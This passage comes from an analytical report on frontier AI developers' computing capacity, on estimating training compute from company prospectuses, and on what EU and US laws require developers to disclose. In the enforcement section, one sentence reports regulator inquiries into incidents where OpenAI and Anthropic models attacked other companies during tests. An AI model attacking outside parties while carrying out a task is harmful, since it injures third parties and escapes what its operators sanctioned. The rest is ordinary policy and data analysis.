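The largest uncertainty is what the "power" figure covers. It probably covers only the computing equipment, but the analysts assign a 10 percent chance that it covers the whole facility, including cooling. In that case, the power available for computing would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. They think this is unlikely, partly because the total would then be just over a million H100 equivalents, which they find surprisingly low.

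The analysts also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its spending. According to press reports, the company spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Its fleet of chips grew throughout both years, so the analysts estimated the rate of spending at each year's end and divided it by the hourly price of a chip. For the end of 2025, this gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents (interval 1.14 to 2.41 million), about 6 percent below the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000. Both sets of inputs probably came from inside OpenAI, which limits how much the agreement proves.

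OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years, but its computing capacity grew about 17-fold from 103,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so a chart of power alone would understate the growth in computing capacity. The early power figures are heavily rounded. A published value of 0.2 GW could mean 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so power growth during 2024 could have been between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold.

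A fourfold annual increase in OpenAI's capacity is similar to the four- to fivefold growth in the compute of leading training runs, but it supports that trend only indirectly. OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion compute budget on research and development in 2024, but only about half of its compute budget in 2025. If its chips at the end of each year were split the same way, its research capacity grew about threefold in 2025, while its total capacity grew 4.5-fold.

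The capacity estimate sets a rough upper limit on how much compute OpenAI could have used in a training run. Half the fleet, running for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, more than five times the estimate for Grok 4's training. To reach that total, OpenAI would have had to combine chips from many sites and stop all other research, so any single run probably used far less.

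### Anthropic's power, according to OpenAI

Anthropic did not publish a comparable figure for its power use. Analysts instead use a figure from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI says the true value could be between 1.0 and 1.9 GW.

Anthropic also uses a wider mix of chips. About half of its power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for the Nvidia and Google chips that make up most of the rest. The weighted average of 865 per megawatt gives a total of 1.19 million H100 equivalents, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The exact split affects the estimate less than the power figure does. Raising the Trainium share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by only 15 percent.

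The memo was meant for people deciding whether to fund OpenAI, so OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. But the memo's figure for Anthropic's power looks high compared with Anthropic's spending. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 at $6.8 billion, or 42 percent of OpenAI's, while the memo implies Anthropic had about 74 percent as much power. Anthropic's draft prospectus later gave $7.3 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). That raises the spending ratio only to 45 percent, and the two companies may not count the same costs.

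Epoch AI suggests several ways to reconcile the figures. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so that the new chips counted fully toward year-end power but cost little in 2025. Its Trainium and Google chips may also be cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Data center evidence gives some support to the higher total. The Indiana campus and a second Amazon site in Mississippi, which probably also serves Anthropic, together account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents, not counting any Nvidia or Google chips.

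### Laboratories inside larger companies

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the difficulty is estimating how much of the parent company's computing power each lab uses. By the end of 2025, Google had bought the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, and about 3.4 million were probably running. Its chief financial officer has said that around half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. That half includes businesses' use of DeepMind's Gemini models, while the other half includes work unrelated to DeepMind, such as advertising. The analysts guess that DeepMind used 35 percent of the Cloud half and 57 percent of the other, or 46 percent overall.

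Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's laboratory gets 52 percent of the company's running chips, with an interval of 33 to 81 percent, and calls this estimate "pretty rough". The table shows the estimates for all five developers.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100 equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
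|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
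| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | Known sites and company statements |

Epoch AI's announcement of the data gives SpaceXAI 615,000 instead of 635,000, a small difference compared with the uncertainty. Even the widest interval in the table, Meta's, has an upper bound less than three times its lower bound. For training compute estimates, the upper bound is nine times the lower when the grade is "Confident" and nearly a thousand times the lower when it is "Speculative".

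The sum of the medians rose from 1.5 million to 6.1 million in a year, or about 4.2-fold, while the world total tripled. The five developers therefore seem to have increased their share of the world's chips, to about 38 percent of those running if the usual delay is one quarter. Growth rates for single companies are much less certain because most of the 2024 values rest on thinner evidence. DeepMind's 2024 interval runs from 214,000 to 775,000, so its growth could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 12-fold, based on the ends of the two intervals.

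These are also estimates of available chips, some of which may have been idle. Epoch AI does not estimate how much of the time the chips were in use.

### How much goes to final training runs

To estimate a company's training runs from its computing capacity, an analyst needs to know how the company divides its compute. Stock-market filings are the best available evidence, because a company that offers shares to the public has to publish a prospectus with audited accounts, and investors can sue if the figures are materially false. False figures in a blog post or a leaked memo carry much less risk for the company.

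MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed how much they had spent on compute for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these sums with the estimated cost of training the models each company had released. They had earlier made a similar comparison for OpenAI, using an estimate of its spending.

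| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. None of the three companies spent even a quarter of its research compute on final runs, although they differ greatly in size and business. These shares measure dollars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a long training run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the cost.

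The prospectuses give only total research spending, so Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each model's FLOP into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price. They took most of the FLOP figures from Epoch AI's database and assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and, for pretraining, a utilization of 15 to 35 percent. They assumed lower utilization for reinforcement learning, which the article gives as 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another. Because a company pays for research before it releases the resulting model, they matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later.

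MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. Much of it comes from Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, although the total used in that calculation still includes the research behind them. It is also unclear which period the spending covers. Another Epoch AI table, which cites the same prospectus, gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If that is right, spending over the full twelve months was higher and the share was lower than 22.6 percent. For Z.ai, the disclosed sum covers outside computing services but not the company's own hardware, so its 12.3 percent share may also be too high.

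Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which could save on experiments. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation holds generally.

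### The prospectuses of Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Of the $8.95 billion, $2.38 billion went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet subtracted that amount and its own estimate of at most $640 million for free use of Claude, which left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its models.

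Anthropic did not divide that remainder. It described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and did not disclose how it chooses between those workloads. It listed the kinds of chips it uses, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but did not give the proportion of each or any power figures. An analyst therefore cannot use the prospectus's numbers to repeat the OpenAI calculation for Anthropic.

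Anthropic also redacted the total of its future compute commitments, so outsiders estimated it before the company published the number. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, estimated $542 billion to $567 billion. Tom's Hardware added up the contracts described in the document and got $782 billion to $807 billion. MarketWatch also estimated up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

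A week later Anthropic filed an amendment with the actual figure, about $895.4 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The estimates had been between 10 and 39 percent too low. The comparison is imperfect because some of the estimates included spending without a fixed commitment, and the official total includes contracts signed after September. Tom's Hardware had also noticed that Anthropic mentioned other deals without describing them, so the estimates could not have included their value. A later version of the prospectus raised the total to $900.9 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

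The amendment brought the accounts up to September. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about half of them from the third quarter. That quarter's $9.9 billion was 4.8 times the figure for a year earlier. Anthropic's computing capacity may not have grown as much, because higher prices can make spending rise faster than the number of chips. The company had bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

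SpaceX stated in its May 2026 prospectus that Colossus 1 and 2 together provided about 1.0 GW, the kind of figure missing from Anthropic's filing. SpaceX's spending figures are harder to use. Epoch AI found that depreciation of AI chips rose by $1.67 billion in 2025 and "infrastructure and cloud computing" by about $1.85 billion, but it found no starting value for the second category. SpaceX also combines the laboratory's accounts with those of X, the social network. Epoch AI could use the prospectus only to set rough limits on how much outside computing the laboratory had rented.

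OpenAI had not published a prospectus when Anthropic filed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a listing in 2026. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked through the writer Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. Because the accounts were leaked, outsiders have no assurance that they will see next year's figures.

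Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. As a listed American company, it must now publish quarterly accounts, which will provide regular figures for its compute costs. Accounting rules require companies to report those costs in dollars but, unlike some AI laws, do not require them to disclose how many FLOP a model took to train.

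### From dollars to FLOP

A rough calculation shows how far Anthropic's accounts are from the number a trend chart needs. It starts with Tom's Hardware's estimate of $5.93 billion and takes all other assumptions from Denain and Wu, including a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for an Nvidia chip using 16-bit numbers. The calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of what Anthropic trained.

| Step | Low case | High case |
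|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share for final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| Price per chip-hour | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Chip-hours for final runs | 190 million | 893 million |
| Utilization | 15% | 35% |
| Total compute of final runs (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

The high result is 11 times the low one. If all the compute went into one model, that model could have used between one-fifth and twice the compute estimated for Grok 4. If Anthropic divided the compute equally among ten models, each used between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The accounts do not show how many models Anthropic spent the money on, and some of it may have gone to models released after June.

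The true total could also lie outside the range. Anthropic's share for final runs is unknown, and if it resembles OpenAI's, the upper limit falls to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Part of the $5.93 billion paid for staff use of Claude rather than training. Chip prices have also risen. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per hour for each H100 equivalent. At that price, the low case would drop to 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Anthropic probably paid much less under its long-term contracts.

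Other assumptions may make the result too low. Denain and Wu chose a low utilization because the two Chinese companies' chips, Nvidia H800s, have slower memory and connections than H100s. At 50 percent utilization, the high case would reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation also treats all of Anthropic's chips as Nvidia's, although Amazon's and Google's chips have different speeds and prices.

Three unknowns produce the factor of 11. The share for final runs contributes a factor of about 2.4, the price 2.0 and the utilization 2.3. If Anthropic disclosed how much it spent on final runs, the range would shrink to a factor of 4.7. If it gave the chip-hours for those runs, as Meta did for Llama 2, the price would no longer matter and the range would shrink to 2.3. An analyst would then need only the chip-hours for each model to plot the models separately on a trend chart.

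## What the law requires developers to report

The European Union and several American states use training compute to decide which AI developers must follow additional rules. The EU's AI Act also requires developers above its threshold to report their training compute to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which must respect its confidentiality. Neither the AI Act nor the laws of California and New York require developers to publish their training compute.

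### Records that European law requires

The AI Act covers companies that offer a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose this threshold because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes that much compute. The test is only indicative, so a model that can do nothing but transcribe speech falls outside the rules even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

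Article 53 of the Act, whose official text is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a developer to keep technical documentation up to date, inform companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The technical documentation covers parameters, compute, data and energy, which includes most of what leading developers stopped publishing in 2023. But the developer has to hand it over only when a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asks for it.

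Business customers receive a shorter list. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires a developer to tell them the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence and maximum input size, and the type and origin of the training data, but not the training compute. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so a developer that considers its parameter count secret could argue for withholding it from customers too. For a mixture-of-experts model, the annex doesn't specify whether to report total parameters or active parameters, which analysts need.

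Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. The number of training tokens and the amount of compute may therefore not appear in any official file.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which collects the required items in one place and marks each as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or customers. A shared form should make the answers easier to compare. Article 53 also lets the Commission prescribe how developers measure compute and energy, so that the documentation will be "comparable and verifiable".

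### Notification above 10²⁵ FLOP

When a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, so under the guidelines they should estimate the model's total training compute before pretraining starts. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking compute, because later training also counts toward the total.

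The notification must give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explain how the developer estimated it. Developers must send this information to the Commission without being asked, whereas they provide the technical documentation only on request. The AI Office should therefore have a compute figure for every leading model put on the European market since August 2025, including those for which outside analysts have no estimate.

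A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but it has to supply evidence. The European Commission strongly advises developers to include the model's architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples and expected benchmark results. A developer that contests the classification may therefore have to reveal more than one that accepts it. The Commission doesn't accept safety measures as an argument, because a model with safeguards still has the capabilities that create the risk.

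If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the company. But to notice the omission, it needs some other indication of the model's compute, and it might have to start from the same rough outside estimates that everyone else uses.

The number of models above the threshold is growing fast. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They forecast that the number above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold common in American rules, will rise from two to between 45 and 148. Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 if investment stalls and about 80 if it booms. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so they have the same gaps as the public record.

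The Commission may raise the threshold to keep up with this growth. Developers of models between the old and new values would then no longer have to notify it, and the official record would leave those models out. Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a regulator could apply this rule only if it knew how much compute the largest run had used, so at least one developer would have to report that figure accurately.

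### How the Commission counts compute

What developers must report depends on how training compute is defined. The Act refers to the cumulative compute used to improve a model's capabilities before release, and the European Commission explains in an annex to its guidelines what developers should include.

| Use of compute | Must the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training that changes the parameters | Yes |
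| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that grade answers during reinforcement learning | No |
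| Testing the model's abilities and risks | No |
| Experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learned | No |

These rules remove most of the uncertainty about the total for the hypothetical model discussed earlier, for which outsiders could defend figures from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the synthetic text was private, the Commission's total would be 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating the synthetic text, but not training the larger model that generated it. If the developer had published the synthetic text, the total for the same model would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

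Developers may use any estimation method. The guidelines describe two, based on hardware and on counting operations, which outside analysts also use. Every operation counts equally, regardless of number format. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgment, and the developer should document its assumptions. A reported value of 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore represent anything from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the second significant figure means little. This margin is still far narrower than that of Epoch AI's best grade.

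The 30 percent margin matters more near the threshold. A developer could report exactly 10²⁵ FLOP and stay within the margin if the true total was between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵.

The margin is much easier for a developer to meet than for an outsider, because the developer can look up in its records how fast its chips ran. In one of its own examples, the Commission estimates that an unnamed language model took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, based on 370,000 hours on H100 chips and an assumption that the chips ran at 50 percent of peak speed. If they actually ran at less than about 35 percent, which is well within the usual range, the estimate would fall outside the margin.

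The guidelines give a second definition of "training compute" for models without systemic risk. It covers only the compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. The official totals for two models just below and just above 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore include different kinds of compute. Anyone publishing a table of these figures would need to state which definition applies to each entry.

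### What Europeans can read

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish only one document about training, a summary of the training content. The summary follows a template from the AI Office, in which developers report the size of the data in broad bands. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

These bands are too wide to show trends. The middle one spans a factor of 10,000 and would include both GPT-3 and Llama 2. The small Qwen3 models are already in the top band. Because that band has no upper limit, a developer could increase its training data tenfold from one model to the next and still report the same band.

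Developers have also been slow to comply. In March 2026, an AI Office official said larger companies had been hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). When enforcement began, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin searched for the summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the 38 summaries the team had assessed mostly received a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Several were hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the model's documentation.

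Some of the faults that AIAL found would also hinder anyone collecting data on model growth. Google published one document for a whole family of models, though it had trained them in significantly different ways. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission may be lawful, because the guidelines treat later development of the same pretrained model as part of one "lifecycle", and OpenAI may have built both models from a common base. AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. Its grades are preliminary and reflect its own reading of the rules, but anyone can check whether a developer has published a summary.

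The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. Neither the Commission nor the press appears to have confirmed that the list has been published. Article 52 doesn't require the list to state how much compute was used to train each model. Most models on the list would have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but the Commission can also add a model because of its capabilities or reach. A model's absence would be even harder to interpret, because the developer might have used less compute, successfully contested the classification or never offered the model in Europe.

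Signing the Code of Practice hasn't led companies to disclose compute figures either. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in the 2025 transparency index, but most of the difference came from matters such as usage policies.

### Confidentiality and enforcement

Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires everyone involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The legal scholars Margoni and King (2026) describe the result as a tiered system, in which sensitive details go to a small audience under confidentiality and information the public needs to hold companies accountable goes to everyone. They add that this protection is limited because EU trade secret law permits some disclosures in the public interest.

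An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favors secrecy in practice, because officials must show that a disclosure is "strictly necessary", a term the Act doesn't define, while a company can often block access just by asserting that something is confidential. This criticism is more convincing for what officials can publish than for what the AI Office can obtain, since a company can be fined for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request from the Office.

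Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. As Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges that the public doesn't see, in which the AI Office and a developer discuss how to meet the rules.

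The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had published no training summary and had not taken part in informal talks. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests over incidents in which their models had attacked other companies during tests. These priorities seem sensible for a safety regulator, but neither account mentions a check of a compute total, so it is unclear whether anyone has tested the figures that developers submitted.

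Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This group includes Grok 4, which had the largest known training run. GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the cutoff, came under the rules immediately. Models that companies have withdrawn from sale may never enter the Commission's records, so those records are unlikely to fill the gaps in the trend data for 2023 and 2024.

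### American federal and state rules

The United States had a federal reporting duty for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. The order didn't specifically require them to report a model's total FLOP.

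Anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. That threshold is roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips running 16-bit arithmetic. With a complete set of these reports, the government could have independently judged whether a company's claims about a training run were plausible.

The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, and the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that September. The government did not publish the reports it received. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had completed its rule. xAI's Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, came out a month later. The order also covered planned training,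 so xAI may have had to report Grok 3, but no public record shows whether it did.

The Biden administration used the same threshold in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from its last days in office. Kumar and Manning treated the framework as one of the main regulatory uses of compute, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Fixed thresholds in American law now come mainly from the states.

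California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers may remove trade secrets from the published documents, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

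SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report its training compute to the public or the state, even though compute determines whether the law applies. A report published under the law implies training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, but this inference is uncertain because a company may voluntarily publish similar reports for smaller models.

A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data for a much wider range of generative AI systems. Developers must post a summary that includes the number of data points, which they can give as a general range. The summaries contain no compute figure. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to give up trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

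New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 in most respects but has a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours. It doesn't require developers to publish training compute. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor who had to check whether a model exceeded a compute threshold would need to see the developer's records, but an audit can confirm a number without making it public.

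| Law | Compute threshold | Compute total sent to a regulator | Compute total published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk | Yes, within two weeks | No |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations | Not specifically | No |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No | No |
| California AB 2013 | None | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | No | No |

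### One model under each law

Suppose a large American company trains a closed mixture-of-experts model with 4 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active for each token. Pretraining on 100 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and reinforcement learning adds 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A larger internal model with a trillion active parameters generated 10 trillion of the training tokens. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, that took another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total under the Commission's rules is 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

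If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission before pretraining begins. The AI Office then knows the approximate total compute months before the public learns the model exists. It can later request the parameter count, details of the training data and the energy use. Business customers in Europe are entitled to the parameter count unless the company successfully claims it as a trade secret. In California, and in New York from 2027, the company must publish its safety documents but does not have to state how much compute it used.

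| Quantity | Regulators | Business customers in the EU | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, give or take 30 percent (EU only) | Not required | At most, that it exceeds 10²⁶ |
| Parameters | On request (EU) | 4 trillion, if not a trade secret | Not required |
| Training tokens | On request (EU) | Type and origin only | More than 10 trillion |
| Energy | On request (EU) | Not required | Not required |

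The public figures give only a lower limit for each quantity. An analyst who also knew the number of active parameters could calculate that pretraining took more than 6 × 400 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only a tenth of the true value. The inference from SB 53 gives a closer limit, about a third of the total. Neither limit would distinguish this model from one ten times larger. If the company were publicly traded, its accounts would also show its total spending on compute, but not the amount spent on this model.

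### Whether developers should have to publish

A company that notifies the Commission has already calculated its compute and documented its method, so publishing the total would take very little extra work. The argument for requiring publication is that only the regulator checks a number kept in its files. Outsiders noticed the conflicting token counts for Google's LaMDA because Google had published them. Outsiders can't audit a training run, but they can compare a published total with the developer's known chips and spending, and with the compute used to train similar models.

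Requiring developers to disclose a figure would also standardize how they calculate it. The Commission has already written a counting rule, but its staff use it in private, while everyone else works with a mixture of definitions. Wan and colleagues doubt that market forces will improve disclosure on many of the subjects where it is weakest, and suggest that governments consider intervening.

Developers' main objection is that the figures are trade secrets. As the comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla showed, this is a weak objection to publishing a compute total alone. It is much stronger if the total is published at the time of notification, because rivals would then learn about a very large model before training had started. Publishing the total when the model goes on sale would avoid most of this harm. Waiting another year would protect companies even more and would hardly affect a long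 trend series, but it would make the data less useful for current forecasts.

The timing of disclosure also affects security. Early notice of an unusually valuable model could help someone plan to steal it, and the location of the chips could help an attacker. A compute total published after release provides no early notice and doesn't reveal the location. Governments might still worry that the total would show foreign rivals how far their companies have scaled up, but those rivals can already test the finished product and can probably estimate its compute to within an order of magnitude.

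Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. A developer could choose the lower of two acceptable estimates or stop training slightly early. It could also train a model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, never put it on the market, and use its outputs to teach a smaller model using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model would be below the European threshold because the training of its parent doesn't count. The Commission could still classify the smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but would not receive an automatic notification.

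Publication could make companies more eager to avoid a threshold if they expect bad publicity from crossing it. It could also expose the avoidance, because an unusual number of models just below 10²⁵ FLOP would be easy to see on a chart. At present the Commission would probably miss that pattern too, since developers don't have to notify the Commission about models below the threshold. A disclosure rule would reveal the pattern only if it covered models on both sides of the threshold, for example every model above 10²⁴ FLOP.

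Regulators could also publish less precise figures. If the Commission added a compute band half an order of magnitude wide to each entry on its list, the invented model would appear between 1.0 and 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An analyst who used the band's logarithmic midpoint would be wrong by a factor of at most 1.8, apart from any error in the developer's own estimate. A band this wide would reveal little about a company's methods. But at a growth rate of five times a year, the largest models would move up by more than one band annually, so the trend would still be visible.

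## How missing and estimated values change a trend line

When the developers of the largest models stop reporting, a trend can look flat while the true values keep growing. Outside estimates fill some of the gaps, but their errors widen the range of growth rates that fit the data, and an error common to many estimates can change the fitted growth rate. These problems matter fairly little over a decade, but over two or three years they can hide a slowdown or create a false one.

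To estimate growth, analysts usually plot the logarithm of each value against the model's release date and fit a straight line:

log₁₀(value) = a + b × date

The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so a slope of 0.70 means growth of 5 times a year. If every value on the chart is double its true value, the line moves up but the slope stays the same. The estimated growth rate becomes inaccurate when the errors or gaps change over time, as they did when leading developers stopped publishing in 2023.

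### The parameter plateau

The parameter counts that developers report for notable models rose steeply until 2022 and have stayed near 1 trillion in the three years since, according to Stanford HAI. Estimated training compute kept rising over the same period. Stanford HAI thinks the plateau probably understates the real growth, because developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose parameter counts for several of the most resource-intensive models.

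Statisticians distinguish between two kinds of missing values. Values are missing at random if, among models with the same known characteristics, such as release year, large and small values are equally likely to be missing. Analysts can then still fit the correct slope, though less precisely, even if many more values are missing for 2025 than for 2020. Values are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, for example because developers withhold the parameter counts of their largest models.

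In the invented example below, four developers each double the size of their model every year. They publish the parameter count if it is below 1 trillion and withhold it otherwise. The counts are in trillions, and withheld values are in parentheses.

| Year | A | B | C | D | True maximum | Reported maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (1.6) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
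| 3 | (3.2) | (1.6) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | (6.4) | (3.2) | (1.6) | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.8 |

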